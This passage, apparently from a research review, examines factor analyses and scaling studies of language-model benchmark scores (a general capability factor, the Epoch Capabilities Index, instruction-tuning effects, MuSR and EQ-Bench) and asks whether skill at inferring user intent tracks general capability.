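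The three-factor solution comes from only 29 old models, and it fits poorly. A standard index of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. However, a Bayesian analysis, which handles small samples better, produced much the same groups of tasks.

### Ability or achievement

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used far more models. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Two less strict selections, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The other three were HellaSwag; GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems; and WinoGrande, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of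 two words.

All the correlations between benchmark scores were positive, with an average of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected four broad abilities under a general factor, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. Its highest loading, 0.96, is for a mathematics test with questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics.

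The battery doesn't directly test understanding of intent, belief or social situations, but two of its tests include items that involve goals. In one HellaSwag item, a woman has a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. The model has to choose what happens next, and it helps to know what the woman and the dog want. In one WinoGrande item, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the model has to say which place is small. The sentence states John's purpose, and the model has to infer from it that the garage is small.

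HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlated at 0.95 with each other. HellaSwag correlated at 0.85 on average with the three tests of general and professional knowledge, and WinoGrande at 0.91. Their average correlations with the five mathematics tests were only 0.51 and 0.61, respectively. This is roughly what one would expect from Carlsmith's argument that models pick up human concepts from human text, since on his account exposure to text matters more than technical skill.

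But difficulty probably explains part of the gap. The median model scored 82% on HellaSwag and 9% on GSM8K. If most models get near the top score on one test before they score much above zero on the other, the scores can't follow a straight line, and the correlation will be low even if both tests depend on the same ability.

Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" because they are not sure that it deserves the word intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) argue in *Defining Intelligence* that intelligence requires success on new tasks, and that current methods of training and testing are likely to yield achievement or expertise instead. A high score on a history exam after memorising the textbook is an achievement, but it is weak evidence that the person would do well in an unfamiliar subject. Benchmark scores may have the same limitation, because language models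 are trained on many textbooks.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor is closer to intelligence or to achievement, and the difference matters for intent inference. If it is closer to intelligence, a model that scores highly on it should be able to handle a kind of request that its training never covered. If it is closer to achievement, a high score mainly shows that the model's training covered the subjects in the battery, and how well the model understands people will depend on how well its training covered that too.

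### One factor in 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, from March 2026, uses data on 156 models and ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The researchers decided how many factors to keep using parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real data with those in random data of the same size. They kept one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance.

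| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following explicit instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 |
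| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Helping a simulated customer | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 |

Again, none of the benchmarks is devoted to intent, belief or social understanding. IFBench tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, so everything the model has to do is stated in the text. It therefore tests little of the inference that an underspecified request requires.

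τ-Bench comes closer, because the model has to hold a conversation with a customer and find out what the problem is. The general factor accounts for 67% of the variance in its scores (0.818 squared). It would be nice to know how much of the other 33% reflects skill at understanding customers, but the score can't reveal this. A model can fail a τ-Bench task because it misread the customer, because it understood the customer and then lost track of this halfway through, or because it made a mistake with the company's software. Some of the 33% will also be noise.

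The single factor also doesn't rule out a separate skill of dealing with people. Factor analysts generally want at least three tests before they trust a factor, and this battery has only one or two that could contribute to a factor for that skill. The skill would therefore have been very hard to detect even if it existed.

### Taking the general factor out

Krakauer (April 2026) assembled a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, covering releases from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42% of the cells contain a score. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82.

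His main analyses use the 19 models that have scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, the programming tasks of HumanEval, and GPQA Diamond. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can infer intent or belief. The full table also includes IFEval, another test of following explicit instructions, but only four models have scores on it. On the five main benchmarks, the first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance after he subtracted each benchmark's time trend. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive after the subtraction and averaged 0.71. They ranged from 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, to 0.90, between GSM8K and HumanEval.

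Krakauer then removed the first component and examined the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor, in which knowledge trades off against code, and school arithmetic against competition mathematics. If he is right, developers who push for better mathematics might also be sacrificing some of a model's ability to infer intent.

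However, removing a principal component produces negative correlations by itself. Call what is left of a model's score on test $j$ its remainder, $e_j$, and the component's weight on that test $v_j$. By construction, every model's remainders satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j e_j = 0.$$

The five weights are nearly equal here, so a model that is above expectation on one test must be below it on others. If the remainders also have similar variances, their average correlation must be about $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ tests, or −0.25 for five. Krakauer found −0.24. Five tests that shared only a general factor would give almost the same average, so this result is not evidence of a trade-off.

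The correlations that remain between particular tests are more informative. After the removal, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. The same two pairs had the highest correlations after he subtracted the time trend. But even these correlations may be unstable, because when he analysed successive periods separately, with seven models in each, the correlation between the remainders of MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from 0.92 to 0.13.

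Small samples also weaken Krakauer's most striking claim, that the general factor is declining. On the five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. He argues that improvement over time can't explain the drop, since each period is short. That seems right, but with only seven models in each period, one or two unusual models could explain it. Measured on four benchmarks, the share falls to 64% among the four models released after that. Krakauer acknowledges the problem and calls much of this analysis descriptive. His permutation tests, which shuffle the scores on each benchmark to see what chance would produce, support one general component in every sample large enough to test, but never support a second component.

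The weights in his analysis are also unstable. When he added a sixth benchmark, which left only nine models with complete scores, HumanEval's weight on the first component fell from 0.45 to 0.20. With so few models, it would be hard to estimate an intent test's loading precisely, even if the table included one.

### A single scale, and a component that tracks Claude

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has probably done the most to turn the general factor into a practical tool. It starts with rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks rank the models and ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, though Epoch's description of its method gives the number of benchmarks as 15. Epoch sorts the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median is 0.79 for pairs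 in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, a surprisingly small difference.

Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models that took both tests, and the spread of release dates strongly affects them. One of the benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher than GPT-2 XL on almost any test, so including models that far apart raises the correlation between almost any two tests.

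The Epoch Capabilities Index condenses the scores into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60, GPT-4 should get 50%, and GPT-5 should get 74% if $\alpha_b$ is 1 or 99% if it is 4.

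This method can compare two models with no benchmarks in common, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now requires at least four benchmark results per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for understanding people.

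The index assumes that one number can describe a language model. Ho and colleagues say this is of course untrue, but the assumption can still be judged by how well it predicts scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the statistical model's predictions account for 81% of the variance on average, although it was fitted to those same scores. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse.

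Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, with the highest on GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics and a coding benchmark. The second component is only borderline significant. It has positive weights on tasks where a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component are all Claude models, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI.

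Many of the scores in this analysis are estimates. Where a model hadn't taken a test, Epoch calculated a score from those of the five most similar models. If a model is unusually bad at something it hasn't been tested on, this method gives it an ordinary score, which tends to hide the kind of uneven ability that matters for intent. The benchmarks lean towards technical work, and none is devoted to intent or belief.

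### One deep ability, or many skills improved at once

Epoch's analysis offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. On the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. On the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of them.

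Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Suppose that developer $i$ has a budget $B_i$, spends it evenly on every skill, and gets a score on test $j$ of

$$x_{ij}=B_i+e_{ij},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is an independent quirk. This has exactly the form of a one-factor model. An analyst would find a positive manifold and a strong general factor, and the factor would be the budget. Subtracting the time trend, as Krakauer did, wouldn't expose it either, because some developers have more money than others at any given date.

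If the deep reading is right, a developer who trains a model only to design computer chips should still get a model that understands people better. On the contingent reading, the developer would have to train for that separately. Companies that sell chat assistants have an obvious reason to do so, so today's assistants could be good at inferring intent under either reading. The difference would show up in systems that weren't built to talk to the public.

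Epoch's analysis treats the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agent work, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra investment. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports that reading. The analysis acknowledges that neither is conclusive, since a developer might buy specialised data and still find that the benefits spread to other tasks.

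He proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure it hasn't leaked into training data, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A high correlation would favour the deep reading, because nobody would have been working to improve scores on that test. But outsiders don't know what developers train on, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. The well-known unusual tests are also not a fair sample, because benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them.

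*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* ran something like a small version of this test on ten models, using three tasks adapted from clinical psychology: completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, which seems to support the deep reading. But the image version of the pattern task correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the low figure may have more to do with poor vision than with reasoning. Still, a high correlation for a combined score can hide a task that is only weakly related to the benchmarks.

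An ordinary test of intent inference would do little to distinguish the two readings. Developers train assistants on huge numbers of conversations with users, so both readings predict a high correlation between intent inference and general capability. It would be better to test a kind of request that developers have had no reason to train for. A more direct approach would be to train a model on one skill and see whether the other improves.

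### Why the shares of variance differ

The headline figures run from about half to 90%. Much of the difference comes from the way people do the calculation. For $K$ tests with an average correlation of $\bar r$, the first principal component accounts for at least

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,\bar r}{K}$$

of the variance, and exactly that much if all the correlations are equal. This puts most of the studies on a common footing.

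| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share as reported | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% (three factors) | at least 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general factor of a bifactor model) | at least 75% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) | at least 77% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (first component) | 90% |
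| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% (first component) | 77% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | those from 2023 onwards | about half (first component) | about half |

The conflict between three factors in 2023 and one factor later is smaller than it seems. Burnell and colleagues' data also had a large general component, but their method divides the shared variance among several correlated factors. Similarly, Ilić and Gignac's bifactor model assigns to knowledge and reading some of the variance that a principal component would have included. The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. With an average correlation of 0.71, it is 77% for five tests but under 72% for 50.

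The remaining differences come from which tests and models were used. The three knowledge tests in Ilić and Gignac's battery correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are nearly one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac suspect that the similarity of their tests inflated the general factor. Epoch's collection is more varied, including video, computer use and a factory-building game, and its share is the lowest. A wide range of models raises the share, as Krakauer's time trend shows.

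Language models' scores also contain less noise than people's. A model can answer 10,000 questions without getting tired, and Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median reliability of 0.97. When they looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation dropped from 0.73 to 0.63. That is still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people, so longer tests explain only part of the difference.

### What the batteries can say about intent

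None of these analyses included a benchmark built to measure intent inference, so none gives a loading for it. But researchers have tried dozens of tests, from arithmetic to helping a customer, and nearly all of them correlate positively with the rest, so it would be surprising if a decent test of intent inference had no correlation with general capability.

Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds is a sensible starting point. If intent inference correlated with mathematics at 0.68 and scores were normally distributed, about one in 31 models two standard deviations above average in mathematics would be below average at inferring intent. Such models would be uncommon, but developers release so many models that some could fit this description.

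The true correlation could well be lower. Most of the benchmarks in these batteries ask questions that have a single correct answer and contain enough information to find it. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A request to move a dentist appointment leaves out part of what an assistant needs, and the right response may be a question. Two benchmarks may correlate partly because both reward finding the one correct answer, which a good test of intent inference wouldn't do.

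Results from the tests closest to intent inference don't show which way to adjust the guess. τ-Bench has one of the lower loadings among the ten benchmarks, but its loading is only slightly below that of MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions. HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlate much less with mathematics than with knowledge, but differences in difficulty may explain part of that gap. A better estimate would require giving the same 156 models at least three differently built tests of intent inference and checking whether those tests correlate with one another more than their loadings on the general factor imply.

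## How model size and instruction tuning affect separate skills

Factor analysis shows which scores rise and fall together, but not why. Observational scaling studies test whether different skills respond to the same things, such as model size or tuning. If understanding people improves with size as steeply as mathematics does, a developer who builds a bigger model to get better mathematics will get better understanding too. If understanding people depends mostly on how the developer tunes the model afterwards, one skill could improve without the other.

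### Predicting one test from others

A scaling law describes how performance changes with the resources used in training. Researchers usually fit one to a single family, meaning models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Most families have only three to five models, and training more is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead pooled 77 released models from 21 families. None of these models had been instruction-tuned.

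In a principal component analysis of eight benchmarks of knowledge, science, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and language understanding, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. The first component is close to an average of all the tests, while the second gives more weight to mathematics and code. The third mainly reflects programming.

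The scaling law itself has two steps. Write $S_m$ for model $m$'s scores on the three components, $C_m$ for its training compute, and $A_m$ for its accuracy on some other test. Then

$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,\qquad \sigma^{-1}(A_m)\approx\beta^\top S_m+\alpha,$$

where $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped curve. In the first equation, $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ belong to the family, so one family can get more programming skill out of the same compute than another. Within each family where the training was comparable, compute accounted for over 90% of the variation in the first component. The second equation has no family in it. Once the components are known, it shouldn't matter who trained the model or how.

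This gives a way to predict how strong models will do on a test from how weak ones do. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weak models and accurately predicted how stronger ones would do on four tasks, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Their predictions were much better than those based on training compute alone. They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, with similar success. Some researchers had argued that abilities like these are "emergent", meaning that they appear suddenly at a size that can't be predicted from smaller models. An S-shaped curve can create that impression when few models are tested. Five models spaced evenly along it might score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, and testing only the first, third and fifth would make the improvement look sudden.

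The method also worked for agents, which are models that take actions over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues used results from models no better than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's overall scores on two collections of agent tasks. Both predictions gave programming skill a lot of weight. They also predicted how much models would improve on arithmetic word problems by writing out their reasoning. The improvement depended more on knowledge and programming than on WinoGrande, the fill-in-the-gap test in which some answers depend on a person's purpose.

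None of the tests that Ruan and colleagues predicted measured intent inference. But their success in predicting agent performance is mild evidence that tasks can look unlike the standard benchmarks and still depend on the same few components. Checking whether intent inference also depends on those components would take fairly little work. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models were enough to reproduce their main curves for written reasoning, so someone could give an intent test to a similar number of models and measure how much of the variation the components fail to predict. With so few models, though, it would be hard to tell a separate skill from noise.

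### Is the general component just size?

Kearns argues that Ruan and colleagues' first component, like other general factors, is a proxy for model size. Ruan and colleagues' method extracts the components before accounting for size, and it lets errors specific to individual benchmarks affect them.

Kearns's alternative is the structured capabilities model, published in February 2026. It makes each ability depend partly on size and each score depend partly on ability:

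$$f_m=w\log n_m+\epsilon_m,\qquad x_m=Lf_m+e_m.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of parameters, $f_m$ is a list of five abilities, $L$ contains the loadings, and $x_m$ is the model's scores after a transformation that corrects for guessing and straightens the S-shaped curve. The term $\epsilon_m$ lets two models of the same size differ in ability, and $e_m$ covers effects specific to individual tests.

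Kearns used 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which language models once did worse than the average person. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It was still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted from each score the best prediction based on model size. Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold, but most of the correlation between tasks remains. The result was similar for release date in Krakauer's smaller sample.

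An ordinary factor analysis of these scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the explained variance. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. But the same transformed scores gave almost identical shares (41%, 37% and 14%) without size in the model. The transformation, rather than the allowance for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The five abilities can also correlate, so those correlations could still reflect a general factor.

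A more basic problem with calling the dominant factor a proxy for size is that size accounted for only 47% of its variation. If bigger models are more capable, a good measure of capability should correlate with size anyway.

Kearns also tested how well each method predicts the performance of the top fifth of models on a held-out task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one task about people's schedules.

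One of the 19 tasks tests pragmatics by asking the model to pick the sarcastic statement out of two. Model size alone predicted the best models' scores on this task poorly, with an error of 3.26. Each of the two sets of ability estimates, derived from the other 18 tasks, predicted them with an error of 0.53. This is decent evidence that spotting sarcasm correlates with skills such as logical deduction and reading tables more than size alone would explain.

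The sarcasm task loads most heavily on an ability that starts to rise at a larger model size than simple counting and table-reading, but at a smaller size than tracking shuffled objects. This is some evidence against the idea that models learn human concepts very early, though recognizing sarcasm often requires knowing enough about the world to see that a remark can't be sincere. The task also presents both statements and asks which one is sarcastic, whereas an assistant has to notice an unstated wish without being told to look for it. Kearns acknowledges that these tasks don't assess whether a system is aligned with its users' intentions.

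### A separate slope for each skill

Hardy and colleagues go further in *AI Cartography* (May 2026) by estimating how size and tuning affect several factors at once. They use the same leaderboard as Kearns, so the two studies are not independent. Their data cover 4,287 models submitted by March 2025 and include each model's answers to individual questions, nearly 88 million in all. The regression excludes six models with no valid size.

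The leaderboard's six benchmarks include BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions, GPQA's science questions and the hardest level of MATH. The other two are IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023), which consists of questions about stories.

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model to its five rivals. In the version they use here, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ of benchmark $k$ correctly is

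$$\Pr(y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_{j0}\,\theta_{i0}+a_{jk}\,\theta_{ik}-b_j\big).$$

Here $\theta_{i0}$ is the model's general ability and $\theta_{ik}$ its ability specific to that benchmark. The weights $a_{j0}$ and $a_{jk}$ play the part of loadings, and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. At the same time, every factor has its own regression:

$$\theta_{ik}=\text{constant}+\beta_k\log_{10}n_i+\gamma_k^\top w_i+u_{c(i),k}+\varepsilon_{ik}.$$

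The slope $\beta_k$ is the effect of a tenfold increase in parameter count, and $\gamma_k$ contains the effects of the kinds of tuning recorded in $w_i$. The term $u_{c(i),k}$ is shared by all models from the same submitter. It matters because many entries are slightly altered copies of a few base models, and treating them as unrelated would make the results look more certain than they are.

Fitting this to thousands of questions at once would take too much computation, so Hardy and colleagues drew 500 random samples of questions and averaged the results, giving more weight to the precise ones. They also report a reliability for each effect,

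$$R=\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\tau^2},$$

where $\tau$ is how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, apart from ordinary estimation error. At a reliability of 0.5, that variation is as large as the effect itself.

| Factor | Effect of tenfold size | Reliability | Effect of instruction tuning | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 | 0.99 |
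| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 | 0.47 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

Model size has a large and stable effect on the general factor. Beyond this, it somewhat improves performance on knowledge questions and has little effect on anything else. Instruction tuning greatly improves scores on the IFEval factor, which size barely affects.

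### Why a flat factor doesn't mean flat scores

Larger models may still be better at following instructions despite the −0.08, because the IFEval factor covers only what the general factor does not explain, and every IFEval question depends on both factors.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a hypothetical IFEval question with a weight of 1 on the general factor and 1.5 on the IFEval factor. A tenfold increase in model size adds $1.05-1.5\times0.08=0.93$ to the input of the S-shaped curve, which raises the chance of success to 72%. Instruction tuning instead adds $1.5\times1.82-0.22=2.51$, which raises the chance from 50% to 92%. If the two weights were swapped, either change alone would raise it to about 82%.

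If a similar analysis found that a factor for intent inference did not change with model size, larger models would still get better at inferring intent, as long as the intent questions had some weight on the general factor. The size of the improvement would depend on that weight. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of correctly answering an intent question with a weight of 0.5 on the general factor, and the same chance on a mathematics question with a weight of 2. If making the model 100 times larger raised the general factor by 2.1 and left both specific factors unchanged, its chance of success would rise to 24% on the intent question and 88% on the mathematics question.

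The same care applies to Hardy and colleagues' remark that scaling brings diminishing returns for the complex reasoning in GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. Their slopes for those two specific factors are close to zero, but the slopes exclude whatever larger models gain through the general factor.

### What instruction tuning changes

In the IFEval regression, a model counts as instruction-tuned if the leaderboard records that it was tested with a chat template, the layout of user and assistant turns that tuned models are trained on. The estimate of 1.82 therefore probably combines the effect of the training with the effect of using that template in the test.

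The leaderboard also labels some models as chat models, meaning that developers trained them on human preferences or by similar methods. Hardy and colleagues estimate an effect of −0.84 on the IFEval factor for that label, which seems to contradict the 1.82. They don't state which type of model they are comparing with, so the −0.84 means little by itself, but it can be compared with the −0.86 for models with no training beyond the initial prediction of text. Once the analysis accounts for the template, the chat label makes practically no difference. Since the label and the template often go together, it's hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the template.

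Either way, tuning probably changes whether the model acts on instructions, not how well it understands them. IFEval's instructions are explicit. A user might ask for a reply of at least 400 words, or one with no commas, and a program checks whether the model complied. A model that has had only its initial training may well have learned what "no commas" means, but it was trained to continue text, and a plausible continuation of an instruction is sometimes another instruction. Tuning teaches it to carry out the instruction. A large part of the 1.82 could therefore come from a greater tendency to follow instructions rather than a better ability to infer what the user wants.

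If so, the tendency to follow stated instructions lies mostly outside the general factor, and developers have to train it separately. That fits the objection that a capable system won't necessarily do what people meant, though the evidence covers only simple instructions and mostly small, openly available models.

Like IFBench scores, IFEval scores are weak evidence about intent inference. An assistant told to move a dentist appointment and reply in under 50 words could cancel the old appointment without booking a new one and still get full marks for a short enough reply. A model can also understand the user perfectly and score badly, for instance because it miscounts its words.

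IFBench, a similar test, had a loading of 0.861 on the general factor among 156 models. The apparent conflict with these results likely arises because developers had already tuned nearly all of those models to follow instructions. When every model has had this tuning, it can't explain differences between them, and general capability explains more. A test of intent inference could likewise have a high loading among finished assistants and a much lower one in a sample that includes untuned models.

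### Stories about beliefs and motives

MuSR comes closer to testing whether a model understands people. Sprague and colleagues started each story from a set of facts that determine the answer. GPT-4 then broke each fact into smaller clues, some of which depend on common sense that the story leaves unstated, and wrote a narrative of up to about 1,000 words around them. The 756 questions are of three kinds, which differ a lot in how much the reader has to work out what someone believes or wants.

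**Object placements** are classic theory-of-mind problems. People in a story move objects around, and the reader must work out where a particular person would look for one of them. The right answer is the last place that person saw the object put, or where it started if they never saw it move. The story seldom states who saw what. For example, a barista is busy with a customer's latte art when the manager moves something from the fridge to the storage room, and the reader must infer that the barista didn't see the move. Each person has a one-in-three chance of seeing each move that someone else makes.

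Each murder mystery has two suspects. The murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while the innocent suspect has two of the three, chosen at random, plus something suspicious but irrelevant. Sprague and colleagues kept the word "motive" out of the clues so that the reader would have to infer it. But the innocent suspect lacks a motive in only about a third of the mysteries. In the others, both suspects have a motive, and the answer depends on who had the weapon or could have been there.

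In **team allocation**, the reader has to find the best way to divide three people between two tasks. The reader infers how good each person is at each task from that person's experience and preferences, and also infers how well each pair gets on. This takes some social understanding, but the people's wishes matter only as clues to how well they would work.

Only the object placements always require tracking beliefs. None of the three includes a request that the model has to interpret.

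Hardy and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers the MuSR factor by 1.03, and they suggest that the techniques that make models follow instructions may impair their "soft" reasoning. They also describe a small but significant negative effect of size on this factor. However, their table lists a positive effect of 0.04 with a reliability of 0.07, so there is no good evidence that size affects this factor in either direction.

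The tuning effect is bigger, but with a reliability of 0.47, it varies between samples of questions by about 1.09, slightly more than its own size, compared with 0.18 for IFEval. One reason may be that a sample with many object placements measures something different from a sample with many murder mysteries. Another is that the leaderboard's models averaged only 43% on MuSR. That isn't far above guessing when every murder mystery has only two suspects, and scores near chance are mostly noise.

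Hardy and colleagues also found some support for a trade-off. Every structure they tried predicted a stronger relationship between MuSR and IFEval questions than the data showed, and they take this as a sign that training practices push the two in opposite directions.

The leaderboard's scoring method could produce the same pattern. The model writes its answers for IFEval and MATH, but on the other four tests its answer is whichever listed option it gives the highest probability. The effects of instruction tuning are higher on the two written tests (1.82 and 0.29) than on the four multiple-choice tests (between −1.03 and 0.08). A chat template prepares a model to write a reply, which may distort the probabilities it gives to bare options. Multiple-choice scoring also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning, even though Sprague and colleagues designed the MuSR stories to need several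 steps. A tuned model might therefore score lower on MuSR even if it understands the characters as well as it did before tuning.

If the trade-off were real, developers could be making assistants more obedient to the letter of a request but worse at understanding the person behind it, which would be worrying. Hardy and colleagues have the answers to individual questions, so they could look for the trade-off directly by fitting a separate factor to the object placements. The trade-off would be much more convincing if tuning lowered scores on that factor too, and still lowered them when the models wrote out their answers.

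## Correlations between social understanding, general benchmarks and games

The MuSR stories mix questions about beliefs and motives with other puzzles, so a change in the score is hard to interpret. Other researchers have measured the correlation across models between a test devoted to social understanding and a technical or strategic one. Their results range from 0.97 to slightly below zero. Much of that spread comes from the choice of models and social test.

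### A correlation of 0.97

In EQ-Bench, a model reads a short, emotionally charged dialogue and rates how intensely one character feels each of four emotions. The closer its ratings are to the reference ratings, the higher it scores. Paech (2023), who designed the test, found that scores on its 60 questions correlated at 0.97 with scores on the knowledge test MMLU. The two sets of scores therefore share about 94% of their variance, so a separate skill of reading emotions seems to explain almost none of the differences in EQ-Bench scores.

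However, the 16 models for which Paech lists both scores varied widely in ability. The weakest scored 27% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give, and the strongest scored 86.4%. A model that can barely follow a question will do badly on any test written in English. Among the seven models with MMLU scores between 61% and 71%, the correlation is only about 0.56, according to a calculation made for this reference.

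A drop like this is what one would expect even if the two tests were related in the same way at every level. Suppose EQ-Bench scores follow MMLU scores along a straight line, with the same amount of scatter around the line everywhere. If the correlation is $r$ in the full group, and a subgroup's MMLU scores have only $u$ times the full group's standard deviation, the correlation in the subgroup is

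$$r_u=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

Starting from 0.97, this gives:

| Spread of MMLU scores, relative to the full group | Correlation in the subgroup |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 1/2 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.80 |
| 1/5 | 0.62 |
| 1/10 | 0.37 |

The scatter stays the same size while the differences between the models shrink, so it makes up a larger share of the variation. The correlation of 0.56 is also based on only seven models, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

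The 0.97 correlation is good evidence that a model with GPT-4's knowledge will rate emotions better than one that is close to guessing. It is much weaker evidence about which of two similarly knowledgeable models will do better. The argument that dangerous systems will understand people is about systems far more capable than today's, so comparing models across a wide range of ability is relevant to it. But a wide range usually also includes several generations of models, whose scores can correlate just because developers improved everything at once.

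EQ-Bench scores matched poorly with those from SECEU, a similar test of emotional understanding, which is another reason to doubt that EQ-Bench isolates a social skill. Noise in EQ-Bench itself is unlikely to explain the poor match, because Paech found its scores highly repeatable. Paech suggests that EQ-Bench may capture aspects of broad intelligence. That would support the view that understanding people comes with general capability, but only if rating characters in a dialogue is a fair test of understanding people.

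### Later versions of EQ-Bench

The third version of EQ-Bench consists of difficult role-plays. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares pairs of responses on eight criteria, such as depth of insight, demonstrated empathy and how well the message suits its audience. The wins and losses give each model an Elo rating. The role-plays are closer to what people use assistants for, but the ratings depend on behaviour as well as inference, so a model that correctly infers that a character feels guilty could still lose points for lecturing him.

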